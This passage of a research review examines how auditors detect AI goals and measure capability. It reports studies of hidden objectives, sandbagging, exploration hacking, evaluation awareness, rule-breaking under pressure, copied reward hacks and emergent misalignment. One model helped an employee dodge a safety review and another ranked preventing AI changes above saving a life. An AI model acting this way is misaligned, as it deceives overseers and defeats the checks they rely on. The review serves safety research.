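| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that writes many openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper that gets the model to write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| A tool that adjusts the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools did not read the model's internals. For example, some models gave Anthropic researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally, and the auditor rarely discovered this by chatting with them. When a tool made these models write the user's messages, they invented users who worked at Anthropic. For two of the models, this clue led the auditor to the answer in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations. The honesty tool hindered the auditor because models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating them.

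The auditor's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the models. Across all tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions of it and received the weaker training against confessing, compared with 22.2% for models that had learned from examples and received the stronger training.

These figures also mostly concern propensities rather than goals. For example, one of the planted behaviours was to become increasingly cheerful as a conversation went on.

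In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of training more closely by using seven methods to give small models one of three harmless habits, such as recommending Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit displayed it about equally often. One tool for reading activations identified the habit 41.1% of the time on average. When they passed on the habit less directly, by training fresh models on the first models' outputs, the rate fell to 16.3%. It was 10.8% for models that picked up the habit during a realistic version of ordinary training.

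*How to train your model organism* (2026) found that measures of realism correlate with how well auditing tools perform in medical models, though it does not show that realism is the cause. A goal that emerged by accident in ordinary training might be harder to find than most planted ones.

Some attempts to observe a model's goals look much more successful. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes models with planted objectives, such as advertising an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The researchers found internal features whose strongest examples named the dessert. When they suppressed the features for the three planted objectives, the rate at which the models pursued those objectives fell from 100% to zero. This is strong evidence that the features helped cause the behaviour. But the researchers had trained their tool on transcripts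 in which each objective was already visible, which gave them a large advantage over an auditor who does not know what to look for.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues tested tools on behaviour that had arisen by itself. An AI investigator looked through a model's answers for something unexpected, then changed the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". After the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 answers, so the names had evidently misled the model.

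A second AI system saw the original conversation and a proposed change, and predicted whether the change would affect the behaviour. The measured effect of each change served as the true answer. The second system made its predictions with and without tools for reading the model's activations. None of the three tools improved its predictions, although all three had helped auditors find planted behaviours. Better instructions, more use of the tools and different AI predictors made no difference.

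The researchers suggest that planted behaviour stands out. For example, a model with a secret word may represent that word internally when nothing in the conversation relates to it. Natural behaviour is usually caused by something in the prompt, so its cause doesn't look out of place. The tools generally detected both the cause and the behaviour but failed to connect them. Among the changes that affected behaviour, the written descriptions of activations stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

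The experiment tested explanations of single behaviours, which need not involve a goal, and the tools may do better on other questions. But it shows that an auditor can learn a lot without them. A full investigation cost about $1 to $2. In another case, a model had helped an employee secretly avoid a safety review, and the investigator traced this to a line in the model's instructions telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". An auditor who saw only the original conversation might have inferred that the model had a goal of undermining oversight.

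### Models that recognise a test

Experiments like these show how a model behaves in use only if it behaves the same way when tested. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can change its behaviour. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, mentioned being tested in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models.

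In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) measured how this recognition relates to safety scores. They gave the model Qwen3-32B each of 55 harmful requests 500 times and sorted its answers by what it wrote about tests in its reasoning.

| What the model wrote | Share of runs | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a test | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| The user is testing its abilities | 10.4% | 42.6% |
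| The user is testing its safety | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| The user is testing both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| This is a test, with no purpose given | 4.0% | 77.2% |

Overall, the model refused 44.7% of the time. If it had refused only as often in every run as it did in the runs that did not mention a test, that rate would have been ten percentage points lower. This difference overstates the usual effect, because Zhuang and Aranguri chose the requests that made the model most suspicious. Some requests may also have been so outrageous that they provoked both suspicion and refusal. When every request counts equally, the gap between the first and third rows shrinks from 45 points to 35. The researchers also inserted sentences about testing into the model's reasoning, which changed how often it complied, but their paper is inconsistent about whether compliance rose or fell.

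Other studies disagree about the size of the effect. According to Bharadwaj, researchers at the AI company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that stated awareness of being tested inflates safety scores. Jonnalagadda (2026) cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who added or removed statements of this awareness in the reasoning of openly available models and found little effect on behaviour. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, suppressing internal features linked to fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. An auditor therefore cannot apply the same correction to every safety score.

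### Awareness that a model does not mention

A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no stated awareness in most of the open models it surveyed, but this does not show that they were unaware. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add more type hints (a kind of label) to their code when a task looked like a test, which gave them a behaviour to measure. After they removed every mention of testing from one model's reasoning, it still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests. In a smaller model the difference was 65 points.

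Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their written descriptions of activations to look for unspoken awareness of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that signs of this awareness appeared in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions in coding, although the model never mentioned a test. They appeared on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations.

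Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers had no true answers to compare these measurements with. They instead checked whether the measurements moved in the expected direction. Signs of awareness became more common when they adjusted the model's activations towards awareness, and less common when they adjusted them the other way. More realistic prompts also generally reduced the signs, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

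These checks support comparisons between tests, but they don't show how often the model was aware. In a test where the model could blackmail someone, the method detected awareness less often than the model stated it outright.

A test can leave out situations that arise in use, even if the model does not recognise it as a test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a new model exposed unwanted behaviour that its pre-deployment tests had missed.

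### Finding a goal and ruling one out

The strong reading of the premise is true only in a limited sense. Behaviour does not determine a reward function without assumptions, but auditors can make reasonable assumptions and examine a model's internals as well as its behaviour. The weak reading is much more defensible when an auditor wants to show that a model has no harmful goal.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal like the one in the Marks game. The auditor's method would find such a goal 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the goal is there falls only slightly:

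(0.1 × 0.85) / (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9) ≈ 8.6%

A method that succeeds 58% of the time would lower the chance to about 4.5%. To get it below 1%, the method would have to find the goal at least 91% of the time. Ten independent attempts, each with a 15% chance of success, would find the goal at least once about 80% of the time, but attempts with the same tool probably tend to miss the same goals. The auditor would also have to recognise the correct report among the ten. Sheshadri and colleagues tested only models with planted behaviours, so their success rates are little help in estimating how often an auditor would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

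An auditor who already suspects a particular goal has an easier task, since Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a hypothesis was easy compared with thinking of the right one. If the auditor suspects that the payments agent signs only large frauds, a few dozen invoices of different sizes could provide strong evidence, as long as the agent does not recognise the test. A goal-based audit can therefore justify rejecting an agent more easily than approving one. Advocates of capability-based audits are right that failing to find harmful goals is not enough reason to relax an agent's restrictions.

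## How far goals and tendencies shift

A correct finding about an agent's goal is useful only while it stays true. Researchers have found that new prompts, further training and new settings often change models' behaviour a great deal, but it is harder to tell whether the models' goals change too.

### A new goal or a new situation

Suppose a payments agent checks every invoice on Monday and signs without checking on Friday. It may have acquired a new goal. It may also have had the same goal all week, to clear the queue by Friday evening, and dropped the checks when time ran short. In symbols, the chance of an action *a* depends on both the situation *s* and the goal *g*:

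P(*a* | *s*, *g*)

A change in either the agent's situation or its goal can produce the same jump in careless signatures, but the remedies differ. If the situation changed, the company can move the deadline, and the agent should start checking again. If the goal changed, the agent may keep signing fraudulent documents even after the deadline moves.

Experimenters can keep a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and its instructions fixed while they change its working conditions, or keep the questions fixed while they change the weights. Neither design alone can show whether the model's goal has changed, because a prompt can give a model a new goal without changing its weights. The best evidence of a new goal would be behaviour that persists in unrelated situations and serves the same outcome there.

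### Pressure at work

*PropensityBench* gives a model a simulated job with a safe tool and a harmful one, either of which could complete the task. The instructions forbid the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do. The benchmark has 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation, each run under six kinds of pressure, for 5,874 tests in total.

Every correct call to the safe tool returns an error, and the model learns that the fault lies in the system. It then receives up to 12 messages of increasing urgency. Under time pressure, for example, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour. The other pressures are financial losses, threats to the agent's own operation, offers of power, shortages of resources and hints that nobody is checking. If the model declines to continue, it still receives the next message. Its score is the share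 of scenarios in which it ever uses the harmful tool.

| Model | No pressure | All pressure messages | All pressure messages, harmful tool has a harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
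| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o looked about equally safe without pressure, but under pressure their scores were 12%, 78% and 46%, respectively. An auditor who tested them only without pressure could not have predicted these differences.

Some of the rise, however, comes from extra chances to use the harmful tool rather than from pressure. The score without pressure covers one round of the test, while the full score covers up to 13. If GPT-4o had a constant 4.7% chance of using the tool in each of 13 independent rounds, it would do so in 1 − 0.953¹³ = 46.5% of scenarios, almost exactly the measured figure. The same calculation gives 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, half the measured figure, so something about the later rounds must have changed that model's behaviour. More than 90% of GPT-4o's harmful calls came immediately after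 a pressure message, which also suggests that the messages mattered.

The weights, task and rules stayed the same throughout, so a fixed goal in new circumstances explains the rise in rule-breaking well. A model that aims to finish its task has little reason to break a rule while the safe tool might still work, but more reason after repeated failures. The models' explanations fit this reading, since they most often justified the harmful tool as necessary for the task. In more than 99% of cases where the researchers asked whether the tool was allowed, the models answered "no", so they had not misunderstood the rule.

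The results with harmless tool names suggest that safe behaviour does not always rest on a goal. In one scenario, the researchers renamed a tool from "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" to "enable_direct_log_access_mode". The tool did the same thing, and the instructions still warned against it. Across all scenarios, such changes raised o4-mini's score from 15.8% to 59.3%. An agent that aimed to prevent the damage would avoid the tool under either name. o4-mini seems instead to have had a weak propensity to avoid tools that sounded dangerous, so the comparison does not show that its goal changed.

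The benchmark's finding that capability and propensity are largely unrelated is based on a correlation of about 0.10 between models' scores and their ratings on LMArena, a public ranking of general ability. With only 12 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.50 to 0.64, so a moderate relationship in either direction is still possible. The individual results are more persuasive, since o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both among the strongest models tested but scored 10.5% and 79.0%, respectively.

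### Training on a narrow task

Further training changes the model itself. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of an assistant giving users insecure code without telling them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including wishes to harm people and take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

The size of the effect depends on which questions are asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had selected after the fact because their results were interesting, but 6% were misaligned on 48 questions chosen in advance.

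At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) produced the effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also made models misaligned, although a reward carries much less information than a written example. The researchers suggest that training drew on a representation of bad behaviour already in the model.

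The effect is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code, because any further training can slightly weaken a model's safeguards. Only two models became consistently more misaligned than their copies in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. The larger, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored on average 3.7 points lower than its secure-code copy on a ten-point alignment scale.

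In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early would have avoided the problem while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. Training on reckless medical advice made all 12 models more misaligned, and early stopping never prevented this without a larger loss of skill. Medical advice is closer to the test questions about safety and harm, so some of this difference reflects what the training taught directly.

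The questions were the same before and after training, so the results reflect a change in the models' tendencies, not in their circumstances. It is less clear that the models acquired goals, because the tests mostly scored written answers, not actions that served one outcome across many situations. The answers also varied with the training data, which looks more like a change of character than the adoption of one particular aim. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users more harmful advice.

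The change is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which cut its misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well. This matters to a goal-based auditor because a developer can repair a model with little training, but anyone else who can train it may be able to undo the repair just as easily.

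A company knows when it has retrained its own agent, so it can require a new audit before using it. But it may get no warning when a hostile web page enters the agent's prompt.

### Which benchmark and which judge

An auditor who repeats a safety test after training may still reach the wrong conclusion. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on harmless material, such as school mathematics and science questions. They then asked each model 1,840 safety questions from four sets.

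After training on the mathematics problems, one Llama model appeared safer than the original on one set of questions and less safe on another, even though the same judge scored both sets. Using a different judge could also change the result. When the researchers trained models on general instructions, a judge that looked for refusals tended to find more failures than one that looked for harmful content, because a model can respond to a dangerous request without either refusing or giving dangerous help. For the smallest model, the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training.

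Some apparent changes in safety were failures to give a coherent answer. Models trained on multiple-choice questions tended to answer everything with a single letter. The judge wrongly classified many of these answers as unsafe, even though a single letter can't help anyone commit a crime, and the measured harm rate of one Qwen model rose from 27% to 49%.

These results do not explain away emergent misalignment, because Schreiber and Goldstein used controls trained on secure code, and Wang and colleagues excluded incoherent answers and checked samples by hand. But the measured effect of training depends partly on the questions and the judge, so an auditor should use more than one set of questions and more than one judge, keep them the same before and after training, and read some of the answers.

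### Character traits inside the model

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to follow such changes inside a model. A persona vector is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. As *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains, the researchers prompt the model to show a trait, prompt it to suppress the trait, and compare the activations:

*v* = average(*h* with the trait) − average(*h* without it)

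Here *h* is the activation and *v* is the persona vector. The further *h* lies along *v*, the more strongly the model should show the trait. Researchers can change the trait by replacing *h* with *h* + *αv*, where a positive *α* strengthens it and a negative *α* suppresses it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, notes that the procedure needs only a plain-language description of the trait and no retraining. Chen's team found that the vectors predicted, and could control, the personality changes that narrow training produced.

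Wang and colleagues found something similar by another method, looking for internal features that became more active after training on bad advice. One of these, a "toxic persona" feature, perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and suppressing it in misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

The feature also became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still gave no misaligned answers in the test. Those answers appeared only once the share of bad examples reached between 25% and 75%, depending on the subject. An auditor could therefore detect a shift before misaligned answers appeared, at least for a trait that researchers had already located.

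These traits seem to exist long before anyone trains a model as an assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that they were present within the first 0.22% of the initial training of one open model, OLMo-3. Vectors for these traits, taken from the early model, remained largely effective in the finished assistant. Later training changed how strongly the model expressed the traits but did not erase the vectors.

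A misaligned model also retains some of its earlier internal structure. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training a Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's activations along an honesty direction taken from the original model lowered the rate to between 20.8% and 24.2%. The direction still worked after the harmful training, but it only partly reversed the effect.

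Prompts and training may change a model's character in similar ways. *Personality Vector* (2025) compared a model instructed to have a personality with one trained to have it, and found that their internal states had a similarity above 0.90, where 1 means the same direction. This is only weak support, because two closely related models reading the same questions would probably have similar states anyway.

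The evidence favours the view that a model has a stable set of characters, and that prompts and training bring out different ones. If so, an auditor who reports that a model "is honest" has described its current behaviour in certain conditions. A more durable report would list the characters the model can adopt and what brings each one out. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think such reports are possible. It found that a model's activations on test questions before narrow training could be used to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

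### Agents that see others cheat

An agent can also change its behaviour because of what other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed every agent not to write code that merely satisfied the tests, and to report any task it could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway. The agents' weights never changed during the experiment.

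Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. When teammates could read one another's earlier submissions, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some of this gap may be due to the problems, since a problem that tempted one agent probably tempted its teammates. Vaid therefore also planted records with varying numbers of accepted cheats.

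| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The change in who the agents worked with could have given them permission to cheat, a method or a new goal. Permission matters. When the instructions for single agents added only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, although they had no cheat to copy. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and their instructions lacked that sentence. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

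The remaining 68% suggest that agents also used the cheat because it worked. In a further experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Agents may have kept the same goal of submitting code that passes, since the record showed them how to reach it and suggested that nobody would object.

The agents' cheating carried over only partly to new work, which suggests that they had not acquired a lasting goal of cheating. In a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The influence came mostly from the conversation itself, so an operator could largely remove it by starting a new one.

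Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents. On one problem, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents without one. On another problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that nobody had labelled, but 82% still copied a cheat that the system had accepted.

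Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Seeing such a cheat therefore does not affect every model in the same way. However, Vaid notes that another study found an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. An auditor cannot safely assume that a result from one version or setting holds for another.

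### Do models have stable preferences?

The best-known evidence of stability comes from *Utility Engineering* by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders to measure how often a model chose each option.

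They then looked for a single scale of value that could explain the choices. In their model, each outcome *x* has an average value *μ(x)* and some random variation *σ(x)*, and the chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ(x)* − *μ(y)*) / √(*σ(x)*² + *σ(y)*²))

Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, which turns a difference in value into a probability. If *x* is worth one unit more than *y* and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 92% of the time.

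A good fit means the choices are consistent. The researchers also counted cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. Larger models were more consistent. Some preferences were unwelcome, such as models valuing themselves above people. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models in a meaningful sense.

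Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, reply that such tests vary the wording but not the task. They had five models compare 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The overall ranking of outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. Saving lives, for example, generally stayed above receiving money. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts.

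The rates at which models traded one outcome for another shifted more between contexts. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate in any context was 2.47 times the lowest. That ratio exaggerates the difference because it compares the extremes of five estimates. Between two contexts, the rate typically differed by a factor of about 1.55. Some shifts would still worry an auditor. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI system above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other contexts.

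Trhlik and colleagues also had models choose between countries on traits such as culture and democracy. For one Llama model, a new context changed the choices significantly in 37% of comparisons. Paraphrasing did so in 10%, and changing the randomness of the output did so in 5%, which is about what chance would produce. All five models moved towards countries of the Global South in the video script and towards those of the Global North with no context.

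These results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, because a model can rank outcomes consistently within each context but differently between contexts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model in the later study, was also the most sensitive to context. The results do not establish that its values changed. A model writing a Reddit post may have a fixed goal of writing a convincing post, and so choose what it expects a Reddit user to say. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate changed preferences from changed guesses about what the user wanted.

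Even if a model always ranks outcomes the same way, its ranking might not reflect a goal. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models did better work when the offered reward was an outcome they had ranked highly. They conclude that consistent choices are not evidence that the preferences motivate a model or affect its behavior elsewhere.

### Why predictable shifts matter

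Changes in an agent's behaviour support ignoring its goals only if those changes are hard to predict. If the agent's propensity varies with its situation in a regular way, the auditor can report the pattern, which may stay true even as the behaviour changes from day to day.

Suppose the payments agent signs 1% of frauds in ordinary weeks and 20% in the rush at the end of the month, when a tenth of the frauds arrive. Its average rate is

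(0.9 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 0.20) = 2.9%

An auditor who tested only in an ordinary week would predict 1% and be badly wrong at the end of the month, when the agent's propensity rises twentyfold. Measuring both rates would keep the predictions accurate all month despite this shift. The company could then, for instance, have a person check payments during the rush without restricting the agent for the rest of the month.

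Knowing the pattern also lets the auditor lower the worst-case risk estimate from a capability-based audit. If the auditor has good evidence that the chance of an attempt never exceeds 20% in the situations the company allows, the estimate falls to a fifth, even if the auditor doesn't know which situation will arise.

Some shifts do look regular enough for this. In Vaid's experiments, cheating rose with the number of accepted cheats and fell with the number of warnings. With an unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated after no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. The toxic persona feature became more active before misaligned answers appeared. But the patterns differ greatly between models, as the *PropensityBench* scores show, so an auditor would have to measure each model's pattern, and do so again after further training.

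Attackers are a harder problem. A criminal who can write to the payments agent will look for the message most likely to make it sign, so an average over typical messages is of little use. The auditor needs the highest signing rate for any message the criminal could send, but no set of tests can cover every message. Unless the company can control what the agent reads, the auditor has to assume that some message will work, as Meta's Agents Rule of Two does.

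## Whether power can be verified and how long the result lasts

Critics of goal-based audits object that auditors can't observe goals reliably and that the behaviour they observe instead keeps changing. Audits of structural power also need a target that is reliably observable and stable, and some parts of structural power meet these requirements much better than others.

An auditor can look up the payments agent's permissions in the company's access records, but has to infer from the agent's performance whether it could forge a convincing invoice.

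| Part of structural power | How an auditor checks it | How the check can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | reads the access records, including who can change them | the software may not enforce the records |
| Approval rules | submits test payments with too few signatures | another route may bypass the rule |
| Network limits | tries to reach blocked addresses from the agent's machine | a permitted service may pass messages on |
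| Skill | gives the agent tasks and scores the results | the agent may not try, or the testers may set the task up badly |

The results of the first three checks do not depend on the agent's goals, but they do depend on its skill. An agent that can find flaws in the approval software may get around a rule that the auditor has just confirmed, so an auditor who underestimates the agent's skill may also overestimate how restricted it is.

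### Skill tests assume that the agent tries

An agent's test score depends on how often it tries as well as on its skill:

P(success in the test) = P(tries) × P(success | tries)

Suppose the payments agent produces a convincing forgery in 30 of 100 runs. It may have tried every time and succeeded 30% of the time, or it may have tried in only a third of the runs and succeeded in 90% of those. Both cases give the same score, although in the second the agent succeeds three times as often when it tries. To tell them apart, the auditor needs to know something about the agent's inclinations, which a preference-free audit was supposed to make unnecessary.

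Capability tests mostly err by underestimating an agent, because an agent can hide a skill more easily than it can fake one. The main exception is cheating, which can inflate a score. METR staff check test runs for reward hacks and rescore them where necessary, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could catch models that underperformed on purpose (sandbagged), in an exercise led by the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to imitate a weaker model on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but two of them had odd habits, such as switching languages, that made them look suspicious. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models.

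At first the second team could question the models and read their activations, but not train them. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models, and the only model it judged fit for use was sandbagging. Once it could also train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, which is below the average of two and a half expected from coin tosses.

Training was much better at recovering hidden skills than at identifying which models were sandbagging. Training on a single correct worked example of a task restored a sandbagging model's full performance on that task. The team ran out of time to try this on one of the two sandbagging models, but later analysis showed that it would have worked. The same training also improved some of the harmless models, by ten percentage points in one case, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

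This result is more favorable to capability-based audits than the detection scores suggest, because an auditor measuring what a model can do can use the higher score without knowing whether the model had been hiding the skill or the testers had failed to bring it out.

The method requires the auditor to suspect the right skill and have an example of it. One of the sandbaggers underperformed only on hacking exercises, and training it on other subjects did not restore its hacking skill. Taylor and colleagues also warn that training may restore skills more easily in a model that hides them behind a password than in one that hides them for its own reasons.

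When nobody can supply an example, testers can use reinforcement learning, but Hubinger pointed out that a model could defeat it by never succeeding. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed that this can happen. Models they trained to underperform selectively resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks while still doing well on related ones. Current frontier models also sometimes reasoned explicitly about limiting their exploration when they had enough information about their training. Because the researchers had trained the models that resisted to do so, the experiment does not show that an ordinary model would resist.

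### Lower bounds without upper bounds

A model that tries its best can still fail because of how testers set up the task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can therefore establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. A success shows that the model can do the task, but after a failure nobody has a principled way to tell whether the model would have done better under other conditions.

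In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. Other researchers then built better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. With it, the same model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them given several attempts. An auditor who had taken 5% as the model's limit would have underestimated it by a factor of 14 or more.

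Barnett and Thiergart think the problem is less severe when the danger is people misusing a model. Testers then need only be better than criminals at eliciting the model's skills, and they may have the advantage of being able to train it. They lose that advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights. If the danger is a model acting on its own, being better than criminals is not enough, because the model might use skills that no person has managed to elicit.

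Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a related limit that holds no matter how hard testers work on the model. The proof concerns which inputs the tester and the model can tell apart. For example, a tester may be able to tell a genuine invoice from a crude forgery but not from a skilful one.

- An agent that can distinguish all three can respond to the skilful forgery as if it were genuine. The tester then has no evidence that the agent can tell the difference.
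- An agent that cannot distinguish even the crude forgery has to respond to it as it would to a genuine invoice. The tester, who expects different answers, will notice the mistake.

The tester can therefore detect an agent that distinguishes less than the tester does, but cannot show that an agent distinguishes no more than the tester. A more discerning tester, or several testers who each notice different things, can raise the lower bound, but even they could not detect a model that perfectly imitated a weaker one.

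A model that can tell a forged invoice from a genuine one may still be unable to forge one, so passing such a test does not prove a dangerous skill. But Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model is cooperating. That is an assumption about its goals or propensities.

The same difficulty came up in a review of a real safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Google DeepMind had argued that a model lacked the abilities it would need to scheme against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) sets out a counter-argument that the company had not ruled out sandbagging and had tested the model's awareness of its situation too narrowly. It adds that behavioural tests alone cannot justify a high-stakes decision to deploy a model whose workings are opaque.

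Others accept that tests give only lower bounds but think auditors can still use them. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends conservative safety margins. This is sensible, but the recommendation doesn't specify how large the margins should be, and even a tenfold margin would have been too small for GPT-4 Turbo.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) suggests looking for a model's best performance instead of its average. Testers run a few demanding tasks and help the agent past incidental obstacles, such as CAPTCHAs. The best result is still a lower bound on what the model can do, but it is probably closer to the true limit than the average is.

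Developers also compare models with one another. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, a developer may judge a new model acceptable if it consistently scores below an older one already considered safe. This avoids setting an absolute limit, but the comparison can fail if the new model used less of its ability on the tests than the old one did, or if the testers drew out its skills less well.

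A clean set of results can also justify more confidence without proving anything. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that, above a certain rate of harm, a benchmark of affordable size shifts belief towards safety by an amount that a developer can calculate in advance. In a simple version, a model that succeeds at a harmful task in a share *r* of its attempts will fail *n* independent tests in a row with probability

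(1 − *r*)ⁿ

If the success rate *r* is 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row is about 5%, so 300 failures are good evidence against a rate that high. If *r* is 0.01%, the chance is 97%, so 300 failures are almost no evidence against that rate. A 0.01% success rate could still be a serious risk if an agent can make a million attempts. The calculation also assumes that the model tries as hard in the tests as it would in use and has the same tools.

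### How soon a finding goes out of date

An agent's power can change, just as its goals can. An administrator can give an agent a new permission in seconds, but the change normally leaves a record, and the company can repeat the relevant checks automatically. An agent's skill can grow without leaving such a record. New scaffolding raised GPT-4 Turbo's score without any change to the model, and Barnett and Thiergart note that a model might pick up a missing skill from material it reads during a task.

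The largest changes come with new models. METR measures their progress by "time horizon", the time a skilled human needs for tasks that an agent completes with 50% success. To estimate it, METR's staff measure how long people take on a set of tasks, record how often the agent succeeds at each, and fit a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from task length.

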